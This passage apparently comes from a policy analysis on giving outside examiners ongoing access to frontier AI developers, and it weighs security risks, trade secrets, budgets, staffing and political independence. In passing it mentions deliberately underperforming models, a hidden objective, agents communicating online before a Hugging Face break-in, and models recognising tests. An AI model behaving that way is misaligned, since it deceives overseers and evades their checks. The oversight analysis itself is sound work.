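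The paper adds weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other threats. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. High (H) means the attack would be much harder without that access, medium (M) means the access helps noticeably, and low (L) means it helps only indirectly. A dash means the paper gives no rating.

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence | Weaponisation |
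| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and answers | M | L | – | H | L | M | M | M |
| Internals, to read | H | M | – | M | H | M | – | M |
| Internals, to change | M | – | H | H | M | M | H | H |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | L | M | M | M | M | – |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | H | M | – | M |
| Test data and results | – | M | L | M | H | M | – | L |
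| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | M | – | – | H | – |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | H | H | M |

Letting examiners change a model's internals carries the most risk, but a little extra training was the most reliable way to expose deliberately underperforming models in the experiments by Taylor, Black and colleagues. Hurel and colleagues suggest confining fine-tuning to a sandbox. If examiners retrain an isolated copy and the developer then deletes it, the changes never reach customers.

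Training data is also a difficult case because it was very useful in the search for a hidden objective but could help a rival rebuild the model.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. Google supported the project, and the paper does not consider access for government regulators. The ratings describe what an attacker could do with each kind of access, which may differ from the risk an examiner adds. Any paying customer can try to train an imitation on a model's answers, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing in 2025, so an examiner with similar access adds little to that risk. An examiner who can read the weights adds a lot.

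There is little evidence that examiners' access has caused harm. The closest example in the paper dates from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025, thieves stole the digital keys of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, then used them to take large amounts of customer data. Neither case involved an evaluator of a closed frontier model. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are still theoretical and that companies disclose few incidents, so nobody can say how often examiners' access would lead to a theft.

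### Protections that get in the examiner's way

Some of the paper's remedies barely interfere with an examination. Hardware security keys and expiring log-ins make theft harder, and examiners who are still working can renew their log-ins every few weeks. Secure computing environments let examiners analyse weights without exporting them, much like the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues proposed.

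Another remedy, proposed by Hurel and colleagues, is for developers to log sessions and review patterns of queries. This would help to catch a thief who is copying the model, but it would also show the developer the test questions. The EU's July regulation lets the Commission have such logs switched off for this reason, so the two approaches conflict. As a compromise, a third party could hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of a breach, though somebody would then have to protect the logs too.

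The paper also recommends limited windows for red-teaming, which suit a one-off test, but continuous red-teaming needs ongoing access. A developer could approve a standing programme and still limit each session, as long as it could not refuse the next session because it disliked the last result.

A public agency examining five developers would hold credentials for all five, so an attacker might find it easier to break into the agency than into each company. Separate credentials and teams for each developer would limit the damage, but they would also make it harder for staff to compare the companies' models.

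### Trade secrets and overheard conversations

Examiners inside a company learn things that nobody intended to show them. They may overhear a conversation about an unreleased model, or see on a colleague's screen which experiments have failed. Charnock and colleagues distinguish written secrets, such as a research plan, from tacit knowledge of how engineers solve problems. Examiners still remember what they learned after they leave, even if the company prevents them from taking documents.

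It is reasonable to worry that examiners could leak a company's secrets, although employees have the same knowledge. Hurel and colleagues cite the US indictment of a former Google employee accused of stealing information about the company's AI supercomputers. Charnock and colleagues think examiners under tight restrictions could in some respects be less of a risk than staff, who may be free to move directly to a competitor.

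Most of the proposed protections come from other industries. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems. In patent cases, lawyers read the other side's source code on secured computers and cannot take copies away. An AI developer could similarly give examiners company-managed laptops, limit their access to what the work requires, log what they open, and screen any material that leaves the building. It could also seat them away from unrelated projects and require them to wait before taking a job with a competitor.

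The locked room and the waiting period do little harm to the examination. Company laptops are riskier, since the developer can see which files the examiners open and may work out what they suspect. Examiners could hide their interest by asking for a whole category of records instead of the one file they want, but the records would take longer to read.

Limited permissions and physical separation can do more damage to an examination. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, one team at OpenAI noticed agents on the internet, and another later rebuilt the service the agents had been using to communicate. An examiner confined to either team could have missed the connection. Permissions should therefore be broad enough for an examiner to follow a problem from one team to another, and the developer should explain any refusal. Supervision by the developer's staff can also keep examiners from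 learning about problems, because an employee is unlikely to mention a neglected alert while someone from security is listening.

None of these measures fully deals with an examiner who works at several developers. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is part of its value because it can tell whether one company's monitoring is unusually weak. But a waiting period covers only future jobs, so it doesn't stop knowledge from one assignment influencing advice in the next. Separate teams would reduce that risk but would also somewhat limit comparison between companies.

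### What the public bodies have to work with

The American centre's regular funding is about $10 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $27 million according to NIST's budget submission, or $28 million according to the agency's June slides, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

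The submission lists 34 new posts with their salaries, including two for senior specialists in attacking computer systems. Most of the scientists and engineers would earn $143,913 or $169,279. NIST expects these posts to provide only 25 full-time years of work in 2027, because hiring takes time. Pay and benefits account for about $5 million of the $16 million increase, and equipment for $1.8 million. The submission does not state how much computing power the centre has or would buy.

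NIST budgeted for 93 posts across all its AI work in 2026, so the centre probably has fewer. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* puts the number at about 200, which is hard to reconcile with the budget. It also reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Without the extra money, NIST expected the centre to publish four evaluation reports in 2027, fewer than one for each of the five American companies with testing agreements. With the money, the target is eight, rising to 12 by 2029. These targets exclude the centre's unpublished work.

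Britain spends far more on its institute, roughly $80 million a year if the comparison in ABC News is right. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share of government spending. Comparing shares exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the government.

The EU AI Office can add to its capacity by appointing outside experts, but few people are qualified and many of them work with developers.

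### Staffing continuous coverage of five developers

A rough estimate for a public body covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI might look like this:

| Role | Assumption | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident examiners | Six at each developer, as in the standing METR team that started at Anthropic in October 2026 | 30 |
| Specialist testers | Eight each for hacking, biology and chemistry, and loss of control, shared by all five | 24 |
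| Tracking engineers | Six to run repeated tests on released products | 6 |
| Cover | One more for every five of the above, for leave, training and rotation | 12 |
| Support staff | One for every eight technical staff | 9 |
| Total | | 81 |

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. It applies that rate to everyone, so 81 people would cost about $28 million. IFP's further allowances for overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to about $37 million. That is more than the administration requested for the whole centre, which also has to write standards and study Chinese models.

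The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With ten residents at each developer instead of six, the body would need 108 people and about $49 million. The estimate also covers only normal working hours. Keeping one person on duty at every developer around the clock would take at least 25 more people, because a week has 168 hours.

Computing power could add more to the cost. The $37 million includes only $2.5 million for it, or $500,000 per developer. METR used about $400,000 worth of model time during its short investigation at OpenAI. If examiners used that much at each developer every month, model time would cost $24 million a year and the total would rise to about $58 million. Developers could provide the model time free, as OpenAI did for METR, but then they could also limit it.

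IFP estimates that a minimal centre would cost $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to establish the centre in law, has suggested close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. These figures also cover the centre's wider duties. IFP assumes that most tests can run for years before they need major updates. That looks optimistic, because developers patch known attacks quickly and newer models readily recognise tests.

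Even $100 million a year would be a small sum for a national government. Recruitment is harder than funding, because the 72 technical staff in the estimate would be more than twice METR's entire staff. IFP recommends paying senior researchers above the normal federal ceiling, which was about $195,000 in Washington in 2025. Recruits also give up a lot besides salary. The Next Web reports that Collin Burns left Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to direct the American centre. The White House removed him after four days, which is unlikely to help recruitment.

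### What examinations cost developers

An audit takes up a developer's staff time as well as the auditor's fee. Engineers have to restore old checkpoints and explain logs, security staff vet visitors, and lawyers negotiate terms. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this work may slow or displace other projects. They suggest standard contracts and a single liaison at each company, and note that much of the setup resembles what a company already does for a new employee. Developers could also reuse evidence from the reports on internal use that California requires.

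Missing a problem can be expensive too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident "temporarily slowed model development" and caused great cost and delay to its research. One such incident could plausibly cost more than hosting examiners for a year, but OpenAI published no figure, and nobody knows how many incidents examiners would prevent.

Much of the cost is fixed, which is a problem for smaller firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million and a level 3 audit $5 million a year. Those audits would take 0.2% and 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 5% and 25% at a company with $20 million.

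### Whether close oversight protects the largest companies

Critics argue that continuing access would favour the biggest developers, several of which have asked for it. Large companies can afford the staff, and they would probably help to write the standards. They would also know the examiners personally. If a new model needed an examiner's approval before release, a start-up might wait months for a qualified team while its larger rivals already had one on site.

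Legislators can address part of this problem by exempting small firms. The fuller duties in California's law start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a rule for resident examiners could start higher. Incumbents would then bear a cost that their small competitors avoid. But the exemption could cover the small firms with very capable agents that Gardhouse and colleagues warn about, and it would give a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there.

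A better design would base the depth of examination on what a model can do and the fee on what the company earns. A small developer with a dangerous model would get a thorough test at little or no charge, while a large developer would pay for its resident team, as American banks pay for their supervisors. This would remove most of the financial disadvantage for small developers, but a start-up with 20 engineers would still lose two of them for a month to answering questions.

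Voluntary access is also unfair. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies that let examiners in take on legal and reputational risks that others can avoid by refusing. Requiring every large developer to give access would end the advantage of refusing.

The objection is strongest against a rule that requires approval before any model is released, because delay hurts small firms most, and much weaker against examiners who watch the largest developers and report what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI may well have commercial reasons for supporting such oversight, but these matter less if an independent body chooses which companies to cover and sets the fees.

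### Examiners who answer to politicians

Unlike METR, a public body doesn't depend on a developer's invitation, but it does depend on the government that funds it. Two former government officials told the Associated Press about the American centre's informal reporting to the White House, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November 2026. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead described President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

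In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. That reason is plausible, since test results are of little use to officials who get them too late.

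The same arrangement gives political appointees more control over what the centre tests and publishes. Cairncross reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing reports on advanced models, and Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to both men on 26 June about those reports. The centre still publishes some material, and NIST's news page lists new draft guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. If the centre keeps reporting on Chinese models but not American ones, the public will learn little about the weaknesses of American models.

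In its budget submission, NIST justifies the extra money partly as a way to accelerate the global adoption of American AI and the country's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". This creates another conflict, because an examiner with that goal has a reason to play down a serious flaw in an American model. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem, since it both promoted and regulated the nuclear power industry, and Congress split it up in 1974.

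Congress could give the AI centre a separate mission, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to publish its findings with only dangerous details removed. It could add these protections to Obernolte's bill, which would also authorise funding, according to Roll Call. The protections would make interference easier to see and harder to carry out, but a president would still influence appointments, and Congress could still cut the budget.

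### What money and time can solve

Funding can pay for computing power, examinations of small firms and higher salaries, but training enough examiners would still take years. Security should become easier to manage over time, because developers and examiners can agree on standard contracts and tested environments instead of negotiating each visit from scratch.

Some difficulties would remain even with a generous budget. An examiner who can return at any time needs access that an attacker would also want. Good examiners will learn secrets they can't forget, and the more a developer restricts what they see, the less useful their findings are. The public also has to trust someone to judge evidence it can't see.

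Using several independent examiners would make it harder for a developer or a president to suppress a finding, because a private team inside a company, a government laboratory and a foreign institute would not all answer to the same people. But each examiner would need credentials and would learn confidential information, so adding examiners would raise the risk of leaks.
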